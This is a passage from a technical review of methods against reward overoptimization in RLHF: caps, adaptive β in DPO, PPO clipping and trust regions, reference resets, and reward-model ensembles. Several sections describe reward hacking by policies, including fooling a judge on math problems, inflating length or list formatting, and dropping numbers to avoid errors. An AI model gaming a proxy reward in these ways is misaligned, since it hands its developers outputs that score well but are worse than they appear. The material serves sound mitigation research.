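They also found that the reward model's predicted preference and its policies' actual win rates rose together until the predicted chance of beating the starting model reached about 80%. Beyond that, the prediction became a poor guide to the win rate. This supports some restraint at high scores, though by then the policies had also moved further from the reference policy. The sigmoid is also poorly matched to the problem, because at 80% an extra point of score still raises the reward 64% as much as it does where the sigmoid is steepest.

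Under GRPO, the benefit was smaller. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising, and the sigmoid policy finished near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. The researchers point out that GRPO has no critic to destabilize. GRPO's rescaling of advantages within each group may also matter, because it can undo the sigmoid's flattening of high rewards. If two responses beat the comparison by 5 and 6 points, their sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.004, but in a group of two they get the same advantages as they would with raw scores. A hard cap avoids this because two responses above the cap get equal rewards, and therefore advantages of zero.

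Capping may also matter less when the proxy keeps learning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward comes from a network that learns to recognize expert reasoning and is updated three times per policy update. The researchers tried five clipping ranges on grade-school math with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was between 52% and 58%, with no trend as the range widened, and was 58% without clipping. All the runs also used a KL penalty, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the penalty and how much from updating the reward.

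### When β depends on the gap between two responses

DPO has no separate reward to cap, but several variants change β from one preference pair to another. For a preferred and a rejected response, let $h$ be the difference between the logarithms of their probability ratios. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, so it increases $h$ until $\beta h$ is large enough. The variants set β by the size of the gap between the two responses. This is only loosely related to tightening at high scores, because a mediocre response can beat a terrible one by a wide margin, and two excellent responses may be almost tied.

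Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, raise β as the gap grows:

$$\beta_i = \left[1 + \alpha(M_i - M_0)\right]\beta_0$$

where $M_i$ is the gap in implicit reward, $M_0$ its running average and α a constant between 0 and 1. They had found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on closely matched pairs but tended to help on pairs with a large gap. Their explanation is that easy pairs teach the policy little and invite overfitting.

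Setting a separate β for each pair made results worse. On data with 40% large-gap pairs, this method won 16.8% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 29.2%. Giving every pair in a batch the same β, set by the batch's average gap, raised the win rate to 34.9%. But a shared β can't constrain large-gap pairs more tightly than the others in their batch.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do the opposite. For each pair, they estimate whether a slightly larger or smaller β would separate the responses better, and adjust β in that direction. In practice, this gives a higher β to pairs with small gaps. With Llama 3 8B, their method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 40.3% for DPO and the 43.4% that Wu and colleagues had reported for β-DPO.

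Opposite rules can both beat DPO partly because β has two effects in DPO's loss. A larger β lowers the separation $h$ at which the loss levels off, but it also strengthens the initial push to increase $h$, as Lee and colleagues note. The push is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 strengthens it until $h$ reaches about 8.8 and weakens it after that. Raising β to tighten the constraint on a pair can therefore make the model learn more from that pair early in training.

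*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) separates the effect of relaxing the constraint on pairs with a small reward gap from the effect of tightening it on pairs with a large one. The method measures the gap with a separate reward model and reweights the loss while keeping β fixed. It trains for more separation than the reward model implies when the gap is small, and for less when the gap is large. The table shows each method's wins minus losses against the untrained model on summarization, in percentage points.

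| Training | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42 to 45 |
| Restraint on large gaps only | 48 to 52 |
| Amplification of small gaps only | 80 to 83 |

Most of the gain came from amplification, which means learning more from close pairs. Adding restraint to amplification made no clear difference when the policy sampled its summaries at random, but it gave a net advantage of 5.2 points when the policy always chose the most likely next token.

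The benefit of these formulas also depends on the task. *DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recommend music, books and games, using one chosen item and many rejected ones. It too raises β on easily separated items and lowers it on near misses, but applying the β-DPO formula to its selection of rejected items reduced performance by 0.32%.

A large gap between the preferred and rejected responses can also be a reason to push them further apart. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) keeps β fixed and requires more separation when annotators said their preference was strong. Its best method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, against 16.4% for DPO. That method also adjusts for response length and for uncertainty about each prompt, so the margins may account for only part of the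 gain. β-DPO instead estimates the strength of a preference mainly from the policy's own probabilities.

### What a cap throws away

A cap gives the same reward to every output that scores above it, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the best of these outputs, even when the proxy ranks them correctly.

The earlier example shows how large the loss can be. Its three outputs start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and score 0, 1 and 2. Capping the reward at 1 gives the two highest-scoring outputs the same reward. The table compares the capped and uncapped rewards at the same KL divergence of 0.12.

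| Reward | β | Top output's share | True reward, top worth −1 | True reward, top worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 1 | 6.1% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.81 | 2.8% | 0.22 | 0.31 |

At this divergence, the cap lowers average true reward by 0.02 when the proxy is right and raises it by 0.08 when the top output is an exploit. The loss is small because the capped policy diverges by making the middle output more common. Both effects are larger with weaker penalties. As β approaches zero, the capped policy produces the middle output 90% of the time and the top output 10%. If the top output is worth 2, the average true reward is then 1.1 with the cap and 2 without it. If the top output is an exploit, the average is 0.8 with the cap and −1 without it.

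The usual reply is that differences among the best outputs are worth keeping only if the proxy ranks those outputs correctly. In the example, even a correct ranking isn't enough. At a divergence of 0.12, the uncapped reward does better only if the top output is worth more than about 1.5. If it is worth 1.2, the capped reward still does better, because the proxy ranks the top output correctly but exaggerates its lead.

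Ranking the highest-scoring responses correctly is difficult for a learned reward model. The reward model in the sigmoid experiments agreed with about 70% of preferences on ordinary test pairs, and the rubric evidence suggests that agreement may be even lower among strong responses. In the mathematical discovery task, by contrast, the whole achievement was a tiny improvement in a known bound, which the scoring program could verify. A cap set at the previous record would have given the policy no reward for finding it.

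## Do trust regions allow larger steps for higher-scoring responses?

A trust region limits how far the policy moves in one update, whereas the rules described so far limit how far it moves from a fixed reference policy. The probability ratios in a trust region therefore compare the new policy with the previous one. Some trust regions allow larger steps for higher-scoring responses, but PPO's clipping, the most common kind, sets the same limit for every response that scores above average.

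### A shared budget

Each update uses responses sampled from the previous policy. To estimate how a new policy would score, the algorithm multiplies each advantage $A$ by the probability ratio $\rho$ and averages the results. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* that this estimate holds only if both policies reach the same situations about equally often. In a language model, changing an early word changes the context for every later one, so the estimate gets less accurate as the new policy moves away from the previous one.

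*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) therefore maximizes the estimate subject to a limit δ on the average KL divergence from the previous policy to the new one. Its theory supports a penalty instead, with a coefficient proportional to the largest absolute advantage. But if each step discounts future rewards by 1%, the coefficient is about 40,000 times that advantage, so the penalty would allow only tiny updates.

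The limit in this method, known as TRPO, covers the update as a whole, and the best way to spend it is to move the highest-scoring responses furthest. If δ is small and the policy can take any form, the best ratio is approximately

$$\rho \approx 1 + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{A}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the advantages. At δ = 0.01, a response one standard deviation above average becomes about 1.14 times as likely, and a response three standard deviations above average becomes about 1.42 times as likely. Doubling every reward changes nothing, because σ doubles too.

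### Where clipping stops the gain

PPO replaces the shared limit with a separate one for each sampled action, which in a language model is a token. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The table shows this objective at ε = 0.2, the value that did best in the robotics tests in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

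| Ratio | A = 2 | A = 4 | A = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −3.0 |

For a positive advantage, the objective rises until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. Doubling the advantage doubles the objective at every ratio, but it still stops rising at 1.2. For a negative advantage, the objective rises as the ratio falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8. Clipping doesn't affect moves in the wrong direction, so if a token with a negative advantage has become 1.5 times likelier, the full gradient still pushes its probability back down.

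The size of the advantage does affect how fast a token reaches the limit, because doubling the advantage doubles the gradient. The ratio can also overshoot the limit, since clipping removes the gradient without pulling the ratio back. Clipping matters only when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the same data, because every ratio starts at 1. Ackermann and colleagues take one step per batch, so clipping would do nothing in their experiments, and each response pushes the policy in proportion to its advantage.

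A limit of 1.2 on each token's ratio allows much larger changes in the probability of a whole response. If every token in a 100-token response reached that limit, the response would become more than 80 million times more likely in a single update.

### Penalties that keep the step constant

A quadratic penalty with a constant coefficient $c$ behaves differently from clipping. The objective is

$$\rho A - \frac{c}{2}(\rho-1)^2$$

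and setting its derivative to zero gives a best ratio of $1 + A/c$. With $c = 10$, an advantage of 2 gives a ratio of 1.2 and an advantage of 4 gives 1.4. A constant coefficient therefore allows larger steps for higher scores.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* describes Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) as setting $c = |A|/\varepsilon$, which removes this dependence. The best ratio is $1+\varepsilon$ for every positive advantage and $1-\varepsilon$ for every negative one. At ε = 0.2, raising the advantage from 2 to 4 raises the coefficient from 10 to 20 and leaves the best ratio at 1.2. Among above-average responses, the coefficient rises with the score, as in the Adversarial KL Factor, but only enough to cancel the effect of the larger advantage.

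*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* proposes DRPO, which also multiplies the penalty by the token's previous probability. The best step is then a fixed change in probability instead of a fixed ratio, which lets rare tokens grow much faster. If the permitted change is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.001 can pass 0.5 in five updates, compared with 35 under a ratio limit of 1.2. The paper defends this by arguing that rare tokens are often useful exploration and that even a large ratio moves little probability when a token is rare, but exploits often start out rare too.

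Removing the advantage weight from SPO and DRPO lowered accuracy on contest mathematics and made training unstable. The tests used a 30-billion-parameter model trained at low numerical precision and a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The researchers' settings support only half of their explanation that the boundary becomes too tight for small advantages and too loose for large ones. They report a permitted change of 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Unless their code defines the limit differently, DRPO's penalty only scales each token's gradient by between 0.92 and 1.08, and no token can reach its boundary. With rewards of 0 or 1, removing the weight would then noticeably restrain only tokens whose advantages are close to zero. Because a program checked the answers, the experiment tests training stability and provides little evidence about reward hacking.

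Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that PPO's clipping can also be written as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient, β, for each sample. In their version of the penalty, each sample pushes the policy in proportion to $A + \beta/\rho$. Clipping has the same gradient as setting β to zero inside the limits and to $-\rho A$ where the clip takes effect, so clipped samples don't push the policy. At a ratio of $\rho = 1.25$, a clipped sample's β is −2.5 for an advantage of $A = 2$ and −5 for $A = 4$, because doubling the advantage doubles the push that β must cancel.

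The identity is correct, but "penalty" is an imprecise name for the term because its coefficient is negative whenever the advantage is positive. The identity is more useful for explaining why using one coefficient for everything sometimes works badly. On a simulated four-legged robot, clipping achieved an average return of 2,193, compared with 16 for a fixed β and 159 for an adaptive one. Clipping also did clearly better on a simulated humanoid. On the other five tasks, at least one of the two penalties matched clipping or did slightly better.

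### Room that depends on the sign, or on movement

Some developers use different limits for increases and decreases. DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, lets a token's probability ratio fall to 0.8 but rise to 1.28. This gives rewarded tokens more room to increase, but a token with a barely above-average reward has the same upper limit as the one with the highest reward in the batch. The table compares the ratios at which the incentive to change a token's probability further ends.

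| Limit | A = −2 | A = 0.5 | A = 2 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant quadratic penalty, c = 10 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| PPO clipping or SPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The ordinary limits of 0.8 and 1.2 allow slightly larger proportional decreases than increases. If a token's probability is multiplied by 1.2 and then by 0.8, it ends up at 0.96 of its original value. With an upper limit of 1.28, it ends up at 1.02, so the asymmetric version treats increases and decreases more evenly.

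PPO's adaptive KL penalty, which doubles or halves β after an update, responds only to how far the policy moved. Doubling all the rewards would make the policy move too far, and β would then rise until the steps were back near their target size. Unlike ADRPO, PPO's penalty uses the same β for every response in an update, though the policy still moves further on responses with larger advantages.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. The highest average scores were 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with an adaptive penalty and 0.72 with a fixed penalty. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, so having a limit mattered far more than which kind was used.

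### Small steps in one direction

None of these limits prevents overoptimization, because each update starts where the last one ended. If an exploit's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per update, it is about six times as likely after 10 updates and about a thousand times as likely after 38.

KL divergence from the starting policy can grow with the square of the number of updates. This happens if the proxy scores follow a normal distribution and equal-sized updates all shift them in the same direction. The first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot moved the policy by a divergence of about 0.02. Under these conditions, a hundred updates of that size would produce a divergence of about 200, compared with 2 if the individual divergences simply added up.

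Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at a certain distance from the starting policy. With smaller updates, the policy takes more steps to reach that distance, which gives developers more checkpoints at which to notice the peak, but the distance itself doesn't change. TRPO's theory guarantees that an update never lowers the expected value of the reward being optimized, provided the penalty is as large as the theory requires. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the true reward can still fall.

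*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) limits movement from both the previous policy and the reference policy by weighting each sample by a smooth function of its probability ratios to the two. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gave 14.8% more reward than PPO and 16% lower KL divergence from the reference policy. This is encouraging, though a reward model's score can't by itself rule out overoptimization.

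### Moving the reference policy

Some developers deliberately let the steps add up. In a reference reset, they replace the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps, so the distance penalty starts again from zero. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. After $k$ full rounds, the best policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

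which is also the best policy for a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Five rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one long run at β = 0.06.

By that reasoning, resets should lead to as much overoptimization as a weaker penalty does. Ackermann and colleagues found otherwise when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of summaries that a gold reward model rated above a reference summary.

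| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resets helped three of the four GRPO policies a great deal and made little difference to DPO. With the smaller Pythia model, resets also beat every constant β the researchers tried. At about equal proxy reward, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had a clearly higher gold reward than a run without resets at β = 0.06.

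Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets help only because they gradually relax the penalty. They kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which would produce exactly the same policies as resets if each round ran to its optimum. This schedule did noticeably better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resets. The comparison used only the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it suggests that results depend on how training approaches the optimum as well as on the optimum itself. They attribute the difference to resets holding the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty toward the original reference does not do.

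### Avoiding steep peaks in the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues also noticed that the gradient grew after each reset, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. They argue that if a tiny change to a response makes its proxy reward jump, the jump is probably an error, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy at such a steep peak in reward would lose a lot of it if its parameters changed slightly.

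Gradient regularization penalizes that steepness by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. The penalty doesn't depend on how high the score is or on the distance from a reference policy.

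The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They then had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the policies' responses with reference responses. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
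| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The lead over the KL penalty is small for the two smaller models. In a repeat of the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization had its clearest advantage when the reward model was weak. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

The gains were larger on the grade-school math problems where policies had learned to fool a judge. Gradient regularization raised the larger policy's accuracy to 67.8%, about 12 points higher than the KL penalty did, and the smaller policy's to 41.0%, about 17 points higher. Unlike the KL penalty, it also raised accuracy when a rule checked the answers. But the researchers hadn't tuned either penalty's strength on these problems, so a better β might narrow the gap.

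The method relies on the proxy reward being steep where it is wrong. But a steep reward can also be correct, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. A proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then steer the policy into that region. They saw no such case, but a reward model that overrates every long answer by about the same amount might produce one.

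## Should disagreement between reward models set the constraint instead of the score?

When an exploit and a good answer have the same proxy score, no rule based on that score alone can distinguish them, but other reward models might. Developers can train several models on the same preferences, forming a reward-model ensemble, and expect them to agree on familiar outputs and disagree on outputs unlike their training data. The spread of their scores gives an estimate of how far to trust the proxy.

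### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into a single reward. One takes the mean, one takes the minimum, and one subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

In the earlier example with three outputs, suppose five reward models all score the two common outputs 0 and 1. Four of them give the rare output a 3, but the fifth gives it −2. Its mean score is 2, as before, and its variance is 4. The table shows the best policy at a constant β of 1, with λ = 0.5.

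| Rule | Rare output's reward | Rare output's share | True reward, rare output worth −1 | True reward, rare output worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 6.1% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 0.9% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The mean still ranks the rare output first. The variance penalty ranks it below the middle output, as it would with any λ above 0.25, and the minimum ranks it last. If all five models had given it a 2, every rule would have given it a score of 2. So an ensemble can lower the score of a disputed output without lowering the score of an undisputed one with the same mean.

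### Pessimism and optimism as formulas

The variance penalty looks like a rule of thumb, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a worst case. They treat the ensemble's scores for one output as a probability distribution $p$ over its reward. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence. The output's effective reward is then

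$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ E_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \right\}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary's best choice is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Substituting this back gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. The mean and the minimum are the limits of the same formula. A very large β penalizes the adversary's changes so heavily that the result is the mean, and a β near zero lets the adversary move all the weight to the lowest score.

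The optimistic counterpart reverses the signs:

$$\tilde r = \beta \log E_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

For a normal distribution it equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, so uncertainty now raises the value. Hahami and colleagues derive this formula by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an output succeeds, averaging over the possible rewards, and applying Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. In the example at β = 1, the rare output's value is −0.42 under the pessimistic formula and 2.78 under the optimistic one.

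The variance version is inaccurate when β is small and the scores are far from normal. At β = 0.1 it values the rare output at −18, although no model scored that output below −2 and the exact formula gives −1.84. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten, where eight members score a response high and two score it low, but they still recommend the variance version for small ensembles. Five models can estimate the variance only to within about 71%, and they estimate the finer details of the distribution even less well.

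Their formula also sets a much larger penalty than the one that worked in practice. Coste and colleagues got their best results with best-of-n at λ = 0.5, but the formula would give λ = 50 for the KL coefficient of 0.01 that they used in reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's coefficient to differ from the policy's β, and suggest that tuning λ may compensate when the spread between the reward models' scores doesn't match their real errors.

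If the spread did match, the mean would be the right choice for a developer who wants the highest expected true reward, which depends only on each output's average. Pessimism makes sense for a developer who minds a bad outcome more than a missed opportunity, or who suspects that the ensemble's scores are too high where its members disagree. Optimism suits a developer who will collect new labels on the policy's outputs.

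### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues borrowed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

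With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold reward didn't decline when the ensemble used its minimum score or a variance penalty, even at n = 12,500. It did decline with the mean score when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

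The members of these ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much that matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the one that chose an output also tended to overrate that output.

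The researchers then used best-of-n to pick summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries picked by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

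Taking the minimum can also be misleading because reward models learned from comparisons have no natural zero. The lowest of five scores may simply come from a model whose scores are all low. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model to keep its two scores for a pair of responses centered on zero.

In some reinforcement learning runs, the larger model's score still fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. A language model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more of this decline than the larger model did, which suggests that judges trained on the same data as the proxy can miss its mistakes.

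### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that their ensembles didn't prevent at all. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so their scores didn't reveal the exploits.

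Reward models can agree and still be wrong if their errors are correlated. Suppose each of five models has errors with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The error of their mean then has variance $c + (1-c)/5$, and the expected variance among their scores is $0.8\,(1-c)$. With independent errors, these are 0.2 and 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.92 and 0.08, so the disagreement penalty is close to zero even though the ensemble is almost as unreliable as one model.

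Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move the policy into those regions, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How easily one model could change its mind

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They argue that errors do the most damage when they give an advantage the wrong sign, because training then makes a bad output more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model that would flip each advantage's sign.

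A reward model typically converts an output into a list of internal features $h$ and then adds them up with a list of weights. If the weights change by a vector $v$, the output's advantage changes by $v\cdot(h-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average feature list for the outputs sampled for that prompt. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|}$$

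The method replaces each advantage with its worst value under any change of length up to ε:

$$\tilde A = A\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right)$$

If Δ is smaller than ε, the advantage changes sign, and training pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the setting that worked best for the smallest policy, this happened to 40% of the outputs in each batch.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold reward model rated the final policy's response above a reference response. Ordinary training here is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

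| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The 6.1% looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of ensembles. It is below the policy's win rate before training, and one sample summary mostly repeats the word "help". With a penalty weight of zero, the rule becomes the mean of the models' scores, which Coste and colleagues found almost always beat a single reward model.

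Ono and colleagues write that they chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. They list six KL coefficients for ordinary training and six thresholds for SignCert-PO, but no alternative values for the ensemble's penalty weight. Their ensemble also had three members instead of five, and they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Three reward models with 1 billion parameters did no better than three with 410 million, so model size wasn't the cause.

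The gap also depends on when training stops. Ordinary training reached 55.8% at its best checkpoint before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. With perfect early stopping, SignCert-PO's lead over ordinary training would shrink from 39 points to about 6. The comparison of best checkpoints does not include the ensemble.

SignCert-PO needs careful tuning. With a threshold that reversed only 10% of the advantages, it won 20.3% of comparisons, no better than ordinary training. With 20 times as much preference data, ordinary training reached 64.1% while no setting of SignCert-PO exceeded 56.1%, though Ono and colleagues think the reward model had overfitted by then.

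The method mostly favors high scores over middling ones, even though it is meant to be cautious. If every output's features were equally unusual, it would subtract the same amount from the size of every advantage. Subtracting 1 turns advantages of 4 and 2 into 3 and 1, so the top output gets three times the weight of the other instead of twice. The experiments come close to this case because advantages varied much more than the features' distance from average. A version that ignored the features entirely still won 54.3% of comparisons. So most of the gain came from discounting outputs with near-average scores, whose advantages could easily have had the opposite sign, and little came from restraining unusual outputs with high scores.

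### Robustness to regret

Guarding against the worst case can make a policy so cautious that it fails to use what the proxy gets right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes limiting regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best policy one could have chosen knowing the true rewards.

Suppose an adversary may change the rewards for a prompt by a total of δ. The most damaging change to a policy's expected reward is to cut the reward of its most likely output, so a policy that prepares for the worst case maximizes

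$$E_\pi[r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y)$$

The penalty here is the same whether the most likely output has a high or a low proxy score. A policy's regret, by contrast, grows most when the adversary raises the reward of an output that the policy neglects. The largest possible regret is

$$\delta + \max_y \left[r(y) - \delta\,\pi(y)\right] - E_\pi[r]$$

For the outputs with scores of 0, 1 and 2, again with δ = 2 and no reference policy, the worst-case rule splits the probability evenly between the top two outputs. The regret rule gives the top output 75% and the middle one 25%. If the top output is worth its proxy score of 2, the expected reward is 1.75 under the regret rule and 1.5 under the worst-case rule. If it is worth 0, which is within the adversary's budget, the regret rule's expected reward falls to 0.25 and the worst-case rule's to 0.5.

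The regret rule is therefore less pessimistic, as claimed, but this helps only when extra trust in the proxy is justified. The paper proves that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule if true reward always rises with proxy reward, a condition that excludes exploits.

In training, the regret rule becomes a bonus added to the proxy reward. The bonus is largest for high-scoring outputs that the policy rarely produces, and it shrinks as they become common. The total bonus grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the proxy is less accurate there. So a method meant to protect against proxy errors gives extra reward to rare outputs at the top of the scale, where the ensemble in the earlier example penalized outputs most.

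The researchers tested it on a policy with half a billion parameters and averaged five runs per method. The table shows the highest gain in gold reward during training.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret rule | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.79 |

These scores are peaks, so a late collapse can't explain the ensembles' poor results, though it might in the SignCert-PO comparison. The ensembles may have done poorly because the proxy was already fairly accurate, agreeing with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Coste and colleagues used proxies that were only 60% to 75% accurate, so there were more errors for caution to prevent. The regret rule's lead also depends on how the bonus is assigned. A version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled output peaked at 1.17, below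 GRPO.

### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

An ensemble can also decide which outputs the KL penalty applies to, without changing the reward. In GARDO, He and colleagues penalize only the 10% or so of images in each batch whose proxy scores look least trustworthy. Reinforcement-learning researchers often measure trust by training several value functions, which predict future reward, and comparing their predictions. That would be too expensive for an image generator, so He and colleagues compare the proxy with two small existing reward models, one for aesthetics and one trained on human preferences. Their measure of uncertainty is

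$$U(x) = w(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of the batch that image $x$ beats on the proxy and $w_k(x)$ is the share it beats on the $k$th auxiliary model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% and 50% on the auxiliary models has an uncertainty of 0.5. Using shares makes models with different scales comparable. And unlike a variance, $U$ has a sign, so an image that the auxiliary models rate higher than the proxy does gets no penalty.

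The auxiliary models also differ more than copies of one model trained with different random seeds do. If the proxy only checks whether an image contains the right text, a model that rates aesthetics may give the image a lower score when it becomes noisy and blurred. He et al. report that penalizing about a tenth of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Astrolabe*, bring the idea to video generators and cite GARDO as its source. They rank the clips in a batch with each of $M$ reward models, where a higher rank is better, and calculate

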